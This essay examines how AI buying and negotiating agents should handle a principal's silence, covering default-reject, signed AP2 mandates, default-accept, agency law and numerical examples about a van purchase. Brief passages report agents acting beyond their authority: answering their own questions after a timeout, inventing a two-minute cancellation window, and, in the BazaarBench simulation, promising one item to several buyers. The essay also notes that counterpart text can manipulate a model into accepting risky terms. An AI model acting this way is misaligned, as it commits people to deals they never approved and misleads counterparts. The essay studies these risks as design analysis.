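*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the fullest advice. It treats an approval process without a time limit as a design error, because the agent stalls whenever the reviewer is away. When the limit passes, the software should notify a second reviewer, go to management, or fall back on a safe action, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. Someone who favours declining can accept all of this and have the agent try the business partner first, giving up on the van only if he doesn't answer either.

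### Making a refusal last

A refusal is of little use if the agent can immediately repeat the request, and a language model may do so in its next step because its task is still to complete the purchase. Each repetition gives a tired or distracted person another chance to press the wrong button. If the chance of a mistaken approval is 2% each time, the chance of at least one in twenty requests is about 33%.

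Reminders are reasonable while the response window is open, because an unanswered question isn't yet a refusal. Once the principal says no or the window closes, the software should treat the matter as closed until she reopens it or the offer changes substantially. A price cut from $18,000 to $16,000 would justify a new question, but a cut to $17,990 wouldn't, so a rule that blocks only exact repeats is too narrow.

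The software around the model should keep this record, regardless of how well models follow an instruction to stop. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about which actions need approval, because hostile text could lead a language model to treat a risky request as harmless. The same risk exists in a negotiation, where the counterpart writes much of the text that the model reads and has an interest in getting the question asked again.

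### Whether declining is neutral

Blocking an operation seems safe when it leaves everything as it was. If nobody approves deleting a database, the data are still there the next morning and someone can delete them then. Declining a deal can be less neutral than it looks, because the offer may be gone by morning.

Declining is never better than a hold that costs nothing. The chance of finding another van later doesn't change this, because if the first van sells, the principal has that chance either way.

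Declining can be the better choice when holding costs money. In the fast market, a six-hour hold is worth only about $70, so the agent should decline if the seller wants a non-refundable $100 and gives no firm promise in return. Declining can also be better when holding one deal blocks another. Suppose a second seller offers an equally good van for $18,200 and firmly promises to keep it until the principal lands, but the agent may pursue only one van at a time. Waiting for the second van is worth $1,260, compared with about $770 for the first in the slower market, so the agent should decline the first.

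A more serious difficulty arises when silence ends something the principal already has. In another of UNIDROIT's illustrations, a contract for the supply of wine runs out on 31 December. The supplier offers new terms and says he will treat silence as agreement. The buyer finds the terms unacceptable and doesn't reply, so the old contract ends without a new one. The rule works well for him. But if the buyer runs a restaurant, would gladly have accepted the terms, and didn't reply because he spent November in hospital, the same rule leaves him without a supplier on 1 January.

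For him, the disagreement point is worse than his present position. Suppose renewal has a 90% chance of leaving him $3,000 better off than having no supplier, and a 10% chance of leaving him $500 worse off. An agent that lets the contract lapse gives up $2,650 on average, although it has committed him to nothing. Other contracts renew unless someone objects, so an agent that does nothing accepts another term, and it would have to send a notice to decline. An agent told to "do nothing if I don't answer" therefore accepts some deals and rejects others, depending on clauses the principal may have forgotten.

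Supporters of declining reply that she can list such cases in advance and set a different rule for them. This is easier for renewals than for most surprises, because supply contracts, insurance policies and leases have end dates that she can look up. Settings like Agno's make it possible to program these exceptions and keep default-reject for everything else.

The reply works for the renewals on her list, but fail-safe defaults assume that designers overlook things. If she leaves a renewal off the list, default-reject ends that contract, and losing her only supplier could cost her much more than an unwanted van. She could reduce this risk with a broader exception that has the agent make no new purchases but try to preserve what she already has, for example by extending an expiring contract for a month on the old terms. Even that would commit her to another month's payments, so the agent would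 need her permission beforehand. If she can give that permission for renewals, up to a certain price and for a limited time, she could also give it for vans.

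## The case for proceeding within limits set beforehand

The buyer of the van knows whether her customer has renewed the delivery contract, and she could tell the agent before she boards. The agent would then buy at $18,000 if the customer has renewed and decline if he hasn't, without waiting for her. That instruction is worth $1,400 on average, as much as a firm promise from the seller to keep the van until she lands. It is worth almost as much when vans sell within the hour, if the agent acts at once.

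People who favour this course want the principal to decide early, while she has time to think, and write down what the agent may accept. Her later silence then doesn't matter for any deal within those limits. Default-accept also lets the agent conclude deals while she is away, but it bases the agent's authority on her failure to object rather than on a decision she made.

This works only if she foresees the question. If she writes "up to $18,000" and doesn't think of the contract, the agent buys the van either way, and her instruction is worth only $500.

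### A signed mandate, step by step

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by software agents, is a detailed attempt to put this idea into practice. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since released version 0.2, which adds payments made while the user is away. Google has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, which is drawing on it for new specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

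In AP2, a mandate is a digital record with a cryptographic signature, so anyone who receives it can check who signed it and whether someone has altered it. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay. Both start out "open", which means that they contain conditions but no particular purchase. They become "closed" when the agent ties them to one purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how this works in the "human not present" mode:

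1. The user gives the agent a shopping task, and the agent drafts the open mandates. It must also repeat back to her what it thinks she wants.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it, shows her the conditions. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
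3. She leaves. The agent finds something suitable, and the merchant sends it a signed record of the order.
4. The agent fills in closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the payment against her conditions and releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the order against the open checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment. The agent gets signed receipts for both.

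A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lets an agent buy one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one merchant. The matching payment mandate has a $200 limit, and both mandates expire after an hour.

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. A short expiry limits the damage if something goes wrong with the agent and stops it from acting on an outdated price limit. But an hour would be too short for the van. If the mandate expires while the principal is in the air, the agent needs her answer again and can't get it. The expiry has to cover her whole absence, including any flight delay.

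All these checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. AP2's *Agent Authorization* explains that even well-behaved agents are unpredictable enough to need tighter limits than people do. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests also having ordinary code on the agent's side inspect each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. Because a seller's arguments don't affect this code, it can block a higher price that the seller has persuaded a language model to accept.

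Once the agent has presented an open mandate, it may not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent with permission to buy one van could send that permission to two dealers and end up with two vans. AP2 requires merchants to send receipts, but a dealer whose server has crashed won't send one. The agent then can't try another dealer, and the deal is delayed because the seller, rather than the principal, hasn't answered.

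The agent may still need its principal at the last step. If a merchant can't tell whether an order meets her conditions, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase. According to AP2, a merchant can also require her confirmation when it isn't sure it can supply what she wants, for instance because she hasn't named a specific product. This could easily happen with a used van, which has no catalogue number.

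AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets her limit the amount, payee, payment method, date, number of repeat purchases and total budget. It has no built-in condition for a delivery contract. Developers can define new conditions, but anyone checking the mandate must reject a condition they don't recognise, and a van dealer can't check what her customer decided. She would have to put the delivery condition in the agent's own software and use the signed mandate as an outer limit.

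Programs can misread even a simple price limit. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program records an $18,000 limit for the van as 1,800,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $1.8 million.

Total budgets raise a different problem, because whoever checks a purchase has to know what the agent has already spent elsewhere. In 2026 EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, released a draft framework for comment that would let the companies involved in a payment share records of that spending. The agent buying the van doesn't need this, because it makes only one purchase, but an agent that restocks a warehouse every week would.

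### Limits on what the agent may write

AP2 applies the principal's limits at the checkout. In a negotiation, an agent can commit her much earlier by writing "agreed" in a message, so GAIA, the design for business negotiation described earlier, applies its limits to every message. Zhao and Li define an authorisation boundary as everything the agent may do or promise without consulting its principal. The boundary has thresholds, such as a price band, and prohibitions, such as a ban on using binding language or disclosing personal data.

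Before the agent sends a message, the software checks the draft. If the draft contains binding language, the software rewrites it in tentative terms and marks it for approval. It also asks for approval if the draft goes over a threshold. In one of Zhao and Li's examples, a recruiting agent may discuss salaries between $80,000 and $100,000, and a candidate asks for $105,000. The agent sends the hiring manager a summary with three options: offer $100,000, ask for a bigger budget or keep looking.

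This gives the agent less authority than the salary band suggests. In another example, a candidate accepts $90,000, within the range, and the agent still asks the manager for final approval of the start date. A principal on a flight would get little help from an agent that may discuss a price but needs her approval to close the deal.

GAIA's other useful idea is that the agent may not start to bargain until it has collected a certain share of the facts on a checklist, usually about 70%. For a van, the list might include the mileage, the accident history and whether anyone has a loan secured on it. A price limit of $18,000 is little use if the agent hasn't asked whether the van has been in a crash. But with a simple percentage, every fact counts equally, so an agent could pass with 8 facts out of 11 and still not know about the crash. Zhao and Li suggest weighting the facts as an option. The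 principal could also make some of them compulsory.

Zhao and Li call their framework theory-first and leave large-scale testing to future work, so they have no figures on how often the checks would stop an unauthorised promise. They also note that software trained to spot commitments may miss a paraphrase such as "Consider it sold", which binds a principal about as much as "we agree to buy".

### How high the limit should be

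Suppose the principal doesn't expect to hear from her customer until she is on the flight. She can't tell the agent about the contract before she leaves, but she can still set the highest price it may pay without consulting her.

Let P be the seller's price, somewhere between $15,000 and $20,000, and let p be the survival probability. The van is worth $18,500 to her on average (0.7 × $20,000 + 0.3 × $15,000), so buying now is worth

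18,500 − P.

If the agent holds, she buys only if the van is still there and the customer has renewed, so holding is worth

p × 0.7 × (20,000 − P).

The agent should buy when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Solving for P gives the highest price it should accept without her answer:

P = (18,500 − 14,000p) / (1 − 0.7p)

| Chance that the van survives until she answers | Highest price to accept without her |
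|---|---|
| 0 | $18,500 |
| 0.3 | $18,101 |
| 0.6 | $17,414 |
| 0.9 | $15,946 |
| 1 | $15,000 |

If the van is certain to be gone, the agent's only alternative to buying is no van, so it can pay up to the average value. If the van is certain to still be there, the agent loses nothing by waiting, so it should buy without her only at $15,000 or less, a price she would have no reason to refuse even if the customer hadn't renewed.

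A fixed cap is therefore wrong whenever the speed of the market changes. For a six-hour flight, the right cap is about $17,564 if vans sell at 10% an hour and about $18,446 if they sell at 50% an hour. The asking price of $18,000 lies between the two. If she sets the lower cap and the market is fast, the agent holds, which is worth about $70, when it could have bought for a gain of $500. If she sets the higher cap and the market is slow, the agent buys for a gain of $500 when holding would have been worth about $770.

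The right cap also changes during the flight. Two hours before she lands, a van in the slower market has an 82% chance of still being for sale when she can answer, and the cap has dropped to about $16,486. The agent should be more reluctant to buy without her approval as her answer gets closer.

AP2's amount range has a fixed maximum, so it can't follow these changes. The principal could sign a mandate for $18,500, the most the formula can give, and have ordinary code in the agent's software calculate a lower cap from recent sales and her landing time. If the code gets that cap wrong, the signed $18,500 limit still applies.

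The cap also depends on whether she could find another van. If q is again her chance of finding an equally good one at the same price, p in the formula becomes p + (1 − p)q. With an even chance of a replacement, the cap in the fast market falls from $18,446 to about $17,629, close to the cap in the slow market. So the agent has little reason to hurry in a fast market with plenty of vans.

The formula also depends on the agent's estimate that the customer has a 70% chance of renewing. If the estimate were 50%, the cap for a survival probability of 0.6 would be $16,429 instead of $17,414. It also weights a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained, so if a $3,000 loss would leave her unable to pay her driver, she should set the cap lower.

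### Emergencies

Human agents also face situations that their instructions don't cover. In American law, section 47 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), since replaced by a third edition, lets an agent do what it reasonably believes necessary to save its principal from a substantial loss. The rule applies when something unforeseen has happened, the instructions don't provide for it, and the agent can't practicably reach the principal. The loss must concern interests that the principal has put in the agent's charge, and the two can agree on a different rule.

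English law has a similar doctrine, agency of necessity, which the courts have applied strictly. In *Springer v. Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company was carrying tomatoes from Jersey to London. Bad weather delayed the ship, a strike then delayed the unloading at Weymouth, and some of the tomatoes spoiled. The company sold the tomatoes locally without asking the owner. The Court of Appeal held the company liable because it could have contacted him when the ship arrived.

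Being unable to reach a principal doesn't by itself justify an agent in acting without instructions. In *Prager v. Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), a London firm was keeping furs for a buyer in Bucharest, whom it couldn't reach after Germany occupied Romania during the First World War. The firm sold the furs, and the buyer sued after the war. The judge found for him, partly because furs keep in storage and nothing had forced the firm to sell.

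These rules wouldn't let the agent buy the van. Its principal can't be reached, but she foresaw the situation and told the agent not to close without her. She also loses nothing she already has if someone else buys the van. There is a stronger case for letting an agent act for the restaurant owner in hospital, whose wine supply contract is about to lapse. He could suffer a substantial loss without his only supplier, and a short extension on the old terms would prevent it.

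It's uncertain whether an AI agent could use this authority, since section 47 depends on what the agent reasonably believes and was written with people in mind. A principal who wants her agent to have emergency powers, such as extending a contract that is about to lapse, should write them into the mandate. She could also require the agent to try every number it has for her before using them.

### Who is bound when the agent exceeds its limits

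A principal is bound by what her human agent does with her actual authority. She can also be bound by apparent authority, which exists when her own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. If the agent had neither kind of authority, she isn't bound unless she later approves the deal, and the other side can usually claim compensation from the agent for misrepresenting his authority.

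That last remedy is unavailable when the agent is a program, because a program has no legal personality and no money. If it accepts a deal it shouldn't have, its principal or the counterpart bears the loss first, though one of them may have a claim against the company that supplied the program.

The main rules on automated contracts mostly put the loss on the person who uses the program. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that 49 US states have adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions or the terms. An official comment compares an electronic agent to a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts (2025) likewise treat an assistant's acts as the consumer's own by default.

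The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has legal force only in states that enact it, also attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected it. So a seller who receives an offer of $180,000 for an $18,000 van probably couldn't enforce it. If the principal sets a limit of $17,500 and her agent offers $18,000, however, she would probably have to pay, because that is an ordinary price for the van and the seller has no reason to suspect a mistake.

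The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a much larger discrepancy in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, if it stopped receiving enough market data. A fault on Quoine's exchange cut off the data, and the software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that the contracts were valid. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, they considered what its programmer knew when he wrote the software, and found that he hadn't foreseen such trades resulting from a mistake. B2C2 had, in effect, decided in advance what its agent should do without enough market data, and the majority upheld the resulting trades.

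A limit that is only in the agent's prompt gives the principal little protection against the seller. A limit the seller has seen protects her better, because he can't reasonably believe the agent has authority that the mandate plainly rules out. In AP2, the merchant has to check the order against the open checkout mandate, so it would struggle to claim later that it knew of no limits on what the agent could buy. But the principal's price ceiling is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet and the payment processor, and she has good reason not to show it to a seller who is still bargaining. The signed records show what she authorised, but AP2 leaves it to others to settle disputes.

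### Gaps in the limits, and people who set none

The main objection to limits is that they leave out whatever the principal didn't think of. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a second, identical snowboard, a purchase that could have passed any sensible check on the item, the price and the seller. AP2's lists work like file permissions in that the agent can't buy from a merchant who isn't listed. But if the principal forgets to require a clean accident record, the agent may buy a van that has been in a crash. Her omission then counts as permission, which fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent.

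The principal could also tell the agent to stop if anything looks unusual, but the agent would then have to judge what is unusual, and it would need an answer from her each time it stopped. Limits work best for standard goods, such as printer paper or software licences, because little about them can surprise the buyer. They work poorly for a used van, though better if the agent must also get a mechanic's report before it buys.

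The other objection is that few people want to give an agent this authority. PYMNTS, a payments news and research outlet, found that only 6% of consumers would let an agent make a purchase on its own, although more than half would let it search for and compare products. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over*, describes European research with a similar result.

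The 6% may understate support for limits, because an agent that buys "on its own" sounds unrestricted. People might react differently to an agent that can spend up to $200 on one pair of shoes within the next hour. Limits can still be a good choice for those who set them, even though most people are reluctant. But that reluctance matters to designers of negotiating software, because most users may never set limits and the software still needs a rule for them.

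Supporters reply that people can start with a narrow mandate and widen it as they gain experience. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a planned standard under which an agent can begin as a guest and later get read-only or full access to a customer's account. The standard would let customers extend access gradually, but it isn't evidence that they will.

Better evidence comes from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Some of the difference may exist because doubtful users stopped using the tool. Programmers can also undo most of what a coding agent does, whereas a van buyer may be unable to undo the purchase.

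Evidence of an agent's reliability also builds up slowly. An agent that has made 20 purchases without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, assuming the purchases are alike and independent). After 100 purchases without a mistake, the rate could still be as high as 3%. At a 14% error rate, $3,000 errors would cost the principal about $420 per van on average, almost as much as the $500 she can expect to gain by letting the agent buy without her.

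She can collect this experience without the risk. For a few months, the agent could record what it would have done each time it asked her for a decision, and she could compare this with her own answers. If the two match on nearly all orders under $500, she can let it place those orders alone and go on approving the rest. A purchasing department that orders from the same suppliers every day could have a hundred comparisons within months. Someone who buys a van every five years won't collect that many, and she could learn little about how the agent buys vans from good results with printer paper.

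## The case for accepting unless the principal objects

Many principals will never write detailed limits, but they can agree once that small deals go through unless they object. Suppose a principal would approve 95 of every 100 orders her agent proposes. To get what she wants, she has to answer 95 requests under default-reject but only 5 under default-accept. She still has to glance at the orders she would approve, so default-accept reduces her typing more than her reading. But missing a bad order does little harm if she can return it for a few dollars.

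Suppose she gains G from a deal she wants and loses L from one she doesn't. Accepting is then better than declining when the chance that she wants the deal exceeds L / (G + L). An order that saves $15 and costs $5 to return is worth accepting if the chance that she wants it is above 0.25. For the van, the chance must exceed 0.6 if she can't cancel, but only about 0.09 if she can definitely cancel for $200.

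Supporters argue that the principal made a decision when she chose the rule, even though her later failure to object isn't one. That decision is vaguer than a price limit, so they want to confine the rule to deals that are small or easy to reverse.

### Accepting late or accepting at once

An agent can apply default-accept in two ways. With delayed acceptance, it accepts only when the response window closes. The principal can object before then at no cost, but the seller can sell to someone else in the meantime. With immediate acceptance, the agent concludes the deal now and the principal gets a window to undo it. This commits the seller, but the principal pays if she changes her mind.

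Suppose the van's seller agrees that the buyer may cancel for $200 until a fixed hour, and the chance that she is back in time to do so is 0.9. If her customer has renewed the delivery contract, she keeps the van and gains $2,000. If he hasn't, she usually pays $200 to cancel, but one time in ten she is too late and loses $3,000. Immediate acceptance is therefore worth

0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 3,000) = $1,256.

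Holding is worth $1,400 times the probability that the van is still unsold, so accepting immediately is better whenever that probability is below about 0.90. It falls to that level after about 65 minutes in the slower market, where vans sell at 10% an hour, and after 13 minutes in the faster one, where they sell at 50% an hour.

Delayed acceptance does better than holding but still depends on the van remaining available. If it does, delayed acceptance is worth $1,310 with the same 0.9 chance of an answer, because she decides if she answers and the agent buys without her input if she doesn't. It beats immediate acceptance only if the chance of the van remaining available is above about 0.96.

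| Chance that she returns in time | Cost of cancelling | Worth of accepting at once | Holding is better if survival probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1,340 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | $200 | $1,256 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | $1,000 | $1,040 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | $200 | $920 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $800 | 0.57 |
| 0 | Any | $500 | 0.36 |

In the $1,256 case, a ten-point drop in her chance of returning is as bad as a $311 rise in the cancellation fee, so the agent should put more effort into making sure she sees the notice than into negotiating the fee.

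### Merchants, diplomats and shipping states

Contract law doesn't normally treat silence as acceptance, but American sales law makes an exception for minor terms. Section 2-207(2) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute, covers a merchant who accepts an offer but adds terms. In the Maine Legislature's version, *Additional terms in acceptance or confirmation*, those terms bind the person who made the offer, if she is also a merchant, unless her offer ruled out additions, the terms materially alter the deal, or she objects within a reasonable time.

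Under the official comments, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, silence can count as accepting interest on overdue invoices at the usual rate, but not a clause that removes the standard warranties, because that would surprise the other side. The comments call it "fair and commercially sound" to take silence as assent to minor terms, but offer no evidence of how merchants have fared under the rule. The rule also only adds details to a deal that both sides have already made, so it gives little support to an agent that buys a van without an answer from its principal.

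Diplomats can adopt whole decisions through silence. Under a silence procedure, a chairperson circulates a draft, and it passes if no state objects before a deadline. UN members had used a version informally, according to the research institute IISD, before the General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020) made it a formal method when the pandemic stopped meetings in March 2020. States have at least 72 hours to object.

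The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that passed this way between March and August. The Assembly passed 21 of the resolutions on 30 June, mostly to finance peacekeeping. Many of the other items postponed meetings or filled committee seats. The list leaves out drafts that failed, so it doesn't show how often members objected.

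At least one draft did fail. It would have let the Assembly vote without meeting, but a letter from the UN General Assembly (2020) announced in June that the silence had been broken. According to guidance from the UN General Assembly, an objection led to more consultation and perhaps a revised draft with a new deadline. The states couldn't outvote an objector, because voting was technically impossible at the time. The procedure therefore handled routine business quickly and still let states stop what they disliked. But these states had staff whose job was to read the drafts, whereas the van's buyer can't see a proposal while their phone is in flight mode.

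Shipping states began treating silence as consent to treaty amendments because explicit consent took too long. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, explains that amendments to its early conventions usually needed acceptance by two thirds of the member states. As more states joined, an amendment could need more acceptances than the original convention had needed to take effect. The members asked for a faster procedure in a resolution of IMCO (1971), as the agency was then called. This led to tacit acceptance, which Abashidze describes in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*: amendments take effect automatically unless states explicitly reject them within a set period.

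Shanghai Maritime University describes how states amend SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea. Two thirds of the states present and voting must first adopt the amendment. If too few states object to block it over a period of at least a year, the amendment counts as accepted and takes effect six months later. Changes to chapter I, the general provisions, still need explicit acceptance.

This is faster than waiting for two thirds of the members to reply, but still slow. According to the legal database i-law, amendments adopted in May 2016 and May 2018 all took effect on 1 January 2020. The procedure does give shipbuilders and governments a date they can plan around. The states' silence also follows a vote on the exact text. An agent that asks its principal about an $18,000 van she has never heard of has much less reason to read her silence as agreement.

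### Agents that don't wait for a yes

Amazon's shopping assistant can already buy a product without final approval and give the customer time to cancel. The customer tells the assistant to buy the product when its price falls to a target, and the assistant orders it without asking again. When Modern Retail tested the feature for *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the customer had to tick an "Auto Buy" box once and had 24 hours to cancel each purchase before it shipped.

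Only Prime members can use the feature. Amazon charges their default card, ships to their default address, and keeps each request active for six months. It notifies customers of each purchase and lets them cancel free for 24 hours. Amazon renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) found that the 24-hour right was still in Amazon's terms and that the feature covers only goods shipped from Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon reports an average saving of 20% per purchase but not how many customers cancel, which would be a better guide to how often the assistant buys something unwanted.

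The feature combines a mandate with default-accept. The customer has already set the product and the price, and the undo window lets her cancel if she forgot something, such as the identical headphones her sister gave her last week. Amazon doesn't do this for every automated purchase. Its "Scheduled Actions" for regular supplies such as pet food can fill a customer's cart every month, but she has to check out herself.

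Several coding agents take silence as approval without any such price limit. Google's agent Jules asks the user to approve its plan, but a timer eventually approves it if the user goes to another page, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. Google later added a second agent to criticise plans that no human has to review. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. That suggests a second check is useful when nobody answers, although it doesn't show whether the second agent is as good as a human reviewer.

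The software company Cognition says that its coding agent, Devin, by default waits thirty seconds before proceeding with its plan. With Devin 2.1, Cognition announced a different rule, under which the agent waits for approval if it is unsure of the plan and otherwise proceeds and takes comments later. A buying agent with the same rule would order printer paper at once and wait for an answer about the van, if it could judge how unsure it was.

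Anthropic tried a timer in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let the agent continue when the user didn't answer a question. A user writing on TimOnWeb says he looked back at his screen and found that the agent had answered its own question after 60 seconds. This happened three times before he found out why. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the default so that questions stay open until the user answers, but users can still turn the timer on. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, explains that the timer is attractive because without it a single question stops all work while the user is away. The TimOnWeb user was complaining about a rule he hadn't chosen, and that complaint doesn't apply to people who turn the timer on themselves.

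### When silence means that nobody saw the question

Accepting the van deal is worth $1,256 only if the buyer has a 0.9 chance of returning in time to undo it. If the agent sent the notice to an old address, the undo window is worthless, and accepting is worth only $500, the same as buying without one.

A reminder sent to a phone that is switched off fails for the same reason as the first message, so the agent should use a different channel or write to the business partner as well. If each message had an independent 10% chance of failing, sending a second one would reduce the risk that both fail to 1% and raise the value of immediate acceptance to about $1,332. A reminder through the same channel helps less than this because both messages can fail for the same reason.

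Software can also lose the answer. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user's report about the coding tool Cursor, says the time limit can expire while someone is still typing, and the tool then deletes the text and ignores later answers. Another thread on Cursor's forum, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, explains that the tool reports a time-out to the model as the user's choice to skip the question. Requests to change the agent's working mode have the opposite default. They expire after 15 seconds, and the agent can then receive a rejection that the user never gave, according to *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. In both cases the model can't tell silence from a decision, so it has no reason to ask again or to treat the result as provisional.

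Supporters of default-accept reply that the agent should need proof of delivery before it counts silence as consent. The undo window would start when the principal's phone confirms receipt, rather than when the agent accepts. The principal or her software must also set the window's length, since an agent may otherwise invent one, as one did when it gave its principal two minutes. Proof of delivery doesn't show that she read the notice, but it does rule out that the notice went to an old address or failed to reach her on a flight.

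A seller is unlikely to agree to a window that starts whenever the buyer lands. The agent can instead accept a fixed deadline and cancel the purchase itself shortly before then if it still has no proof that the notice reached her. Suppose the buyer only ever fails to return because the notice never reached her. Cancelling in those cases reduces the value of immediate acceptance from $1,256 to $1,186, but removes the 3% chance that she is left with a van she can't use. Most small businesses would probably accept an average loss of $70 to avoid that risk. The result is close to the $200 deposit described earlier, since the van is off the market but the buyer no longer ends up purchasing it by not replying.

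The seller may refuse to let her cancel at all. Amazon can offer 24 hours because it controls the warehouse and can delay shipping. On ordinary marketplace orders in the United Kingdom, buyers have only 30 minutes to cancel before they must ask the seller, according to Amazon's *Order cancellations*. Amazon also lets sellers choose how long buyers have to cancel automatically. One seller of custom goods complained that even a 30-minute delay would take up valuable time before his daily shipping deadline. A man with one van to sell has more to lose by waiting, because another buyer may give up on it.

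The seller might let the principal cancel for a fee. In the slower market, holding for six hours is worth about $770. Accepting immediately is worth more than that as long as the fee is less than about $2,000, because she would have to pay it only 27% of the time. If the seller won't allow cancellation at any price, she can undo the purchase only by reselling the van.

Supporters would also cap the amount. The cap should cover total spending as well as each deal, since 40 unwanted orders at $50 cost as much as one bad purchase at $2,000. ConsumerAffairs' *‘Alexa+ for Shopping’ can now track prices, compare products* warns that automatic buying can lead to overspending and duplicate purchases. A design guide called *Human in the Loop* suggests automatically approving low-risk actions and refusing high-risk ones when a request for approval times out. It recommends not asking for approval at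 all for actions that are reversible and easy to redo.

Finally, silence shouldn't be enough to conclude anything irreversible. Under both the sales code and SOLAS, the more significant changes can't take effect through silence, and coding agents have begun to work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an agent that works without approval prompts while a separate classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Sending an acceptance to a seller seems to fall into the last category, so a coding agent's freedom to proceed is a poor precedent for a negotiator's.

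The agent has to check whether each term can be undone, because a deal can be cancellable as a whole and still include a term that can't be reversed. Suppose the seller takes the buyer's old van in part exchange and collects it the same afternoon. The buyer can cancel the purchase for $200 when she lands, but the seller may already have sold her old van.

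## What a slow answer costs

Accepting first and cancelling later makes sense only if waiting risks a large loss, which depends on the market. In share trading, a few millionths of a second can decide who gets a deal. A company with a quote valid for thirty days can consider it for most of a month without losing anything.

### The van sells, or the price changes

On a six-hour flight in the slower market, where vans sell at 10% an hour, the risk that someone else buys the van costs the principal about $630. If the seller instead keeps the van for her but raises the price, she loses less, because she can still buy it if her customer has renewed. If the price has risen by x dollars when she lands, holding is worth 0.7 × (2,000 − x), which is more than the $500 from buying blind until x reaches about $1,286. Over six hours, a 10% hourly risk of losing the van costs her as much as a price that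 rises by $150 an hour, and few sellers of used vans would raise the price that fast.

The terms can also improve while she is away. The seller would accept $16,000, and he may start to lower his price after an afternoon without callers. If the van is still unsold when she lands and he now wants $17,000, holding is worth $2,100. An agent that treats every hour of delay as a loss will overpay some sellers who were about to lower their price.

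A seller's promise to wait reduces the risk of losing the van, but the seller or its agent can break it. In *BazaarBench* (2026), language-model agents trade in a simulated second-hand market. When the researchers added deadlines and sales targets to the instructions, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107. The agents also agreed 1,921 deals instead of 1,457, so the rate rose only from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per hundred deals. The deadlines and targets seem to have led to more of these attempts mainly by increasing the number of deals. Even at the lower rate, a buyer's agent shouldn't treat a promised hold as certain.

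### What an open offer is worth

A seller may also charge for waiting, and financial economics has a way to estimate a fair charge. Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, pointed out that anyone who keeps an offer open gives the other side a free option, which is a right but not a duty to trade at a fixed price. In the share dealing they studied, a dealer who posts a price can lose money to a trader who hears news and buys before the dealer changes the price. Because the dealer can't tell which traders know more than he does, he sets a wider gap between his buying and selling prices, and all his customers pay for it.

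Suppose the seller promises to keep the van at $18,000 for a day. If the market price of similar vans rises to $18,500, the buyer can take his van and be $500 better off. If it falls to $17,500, she can buy another one instead, and he is left with a van worth $500 less than the price he promised.

A common rule of thumb for the value of such an option is

0.4 × volatility × √time × price.

Volatility here is the typical size of a one-day price change. The 0.4 assumes that price changes follow a bell curve and are as likely to be rises as falls. The average gain, counting each fall as zero, is then about 0.4 times the typical change. With a volatility of 2% a day, an $18,000 price typically moves by $360 in a day, so the option is worth about $144, or 0.8% of the price.

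The cost of a hold grows with the square root of its length, so the first hours are the most expensive. A one-hour hold costs about $29, a fifth of what a full day costs. Six hours cost $72 and a week costs $381.

For a van, these figures are probably much too high. A volatility of 2% a day is typical of a single company's shares, but used van prices move far less from day to day. At 0.2% a day, the same one-day hold would be worth about $14.

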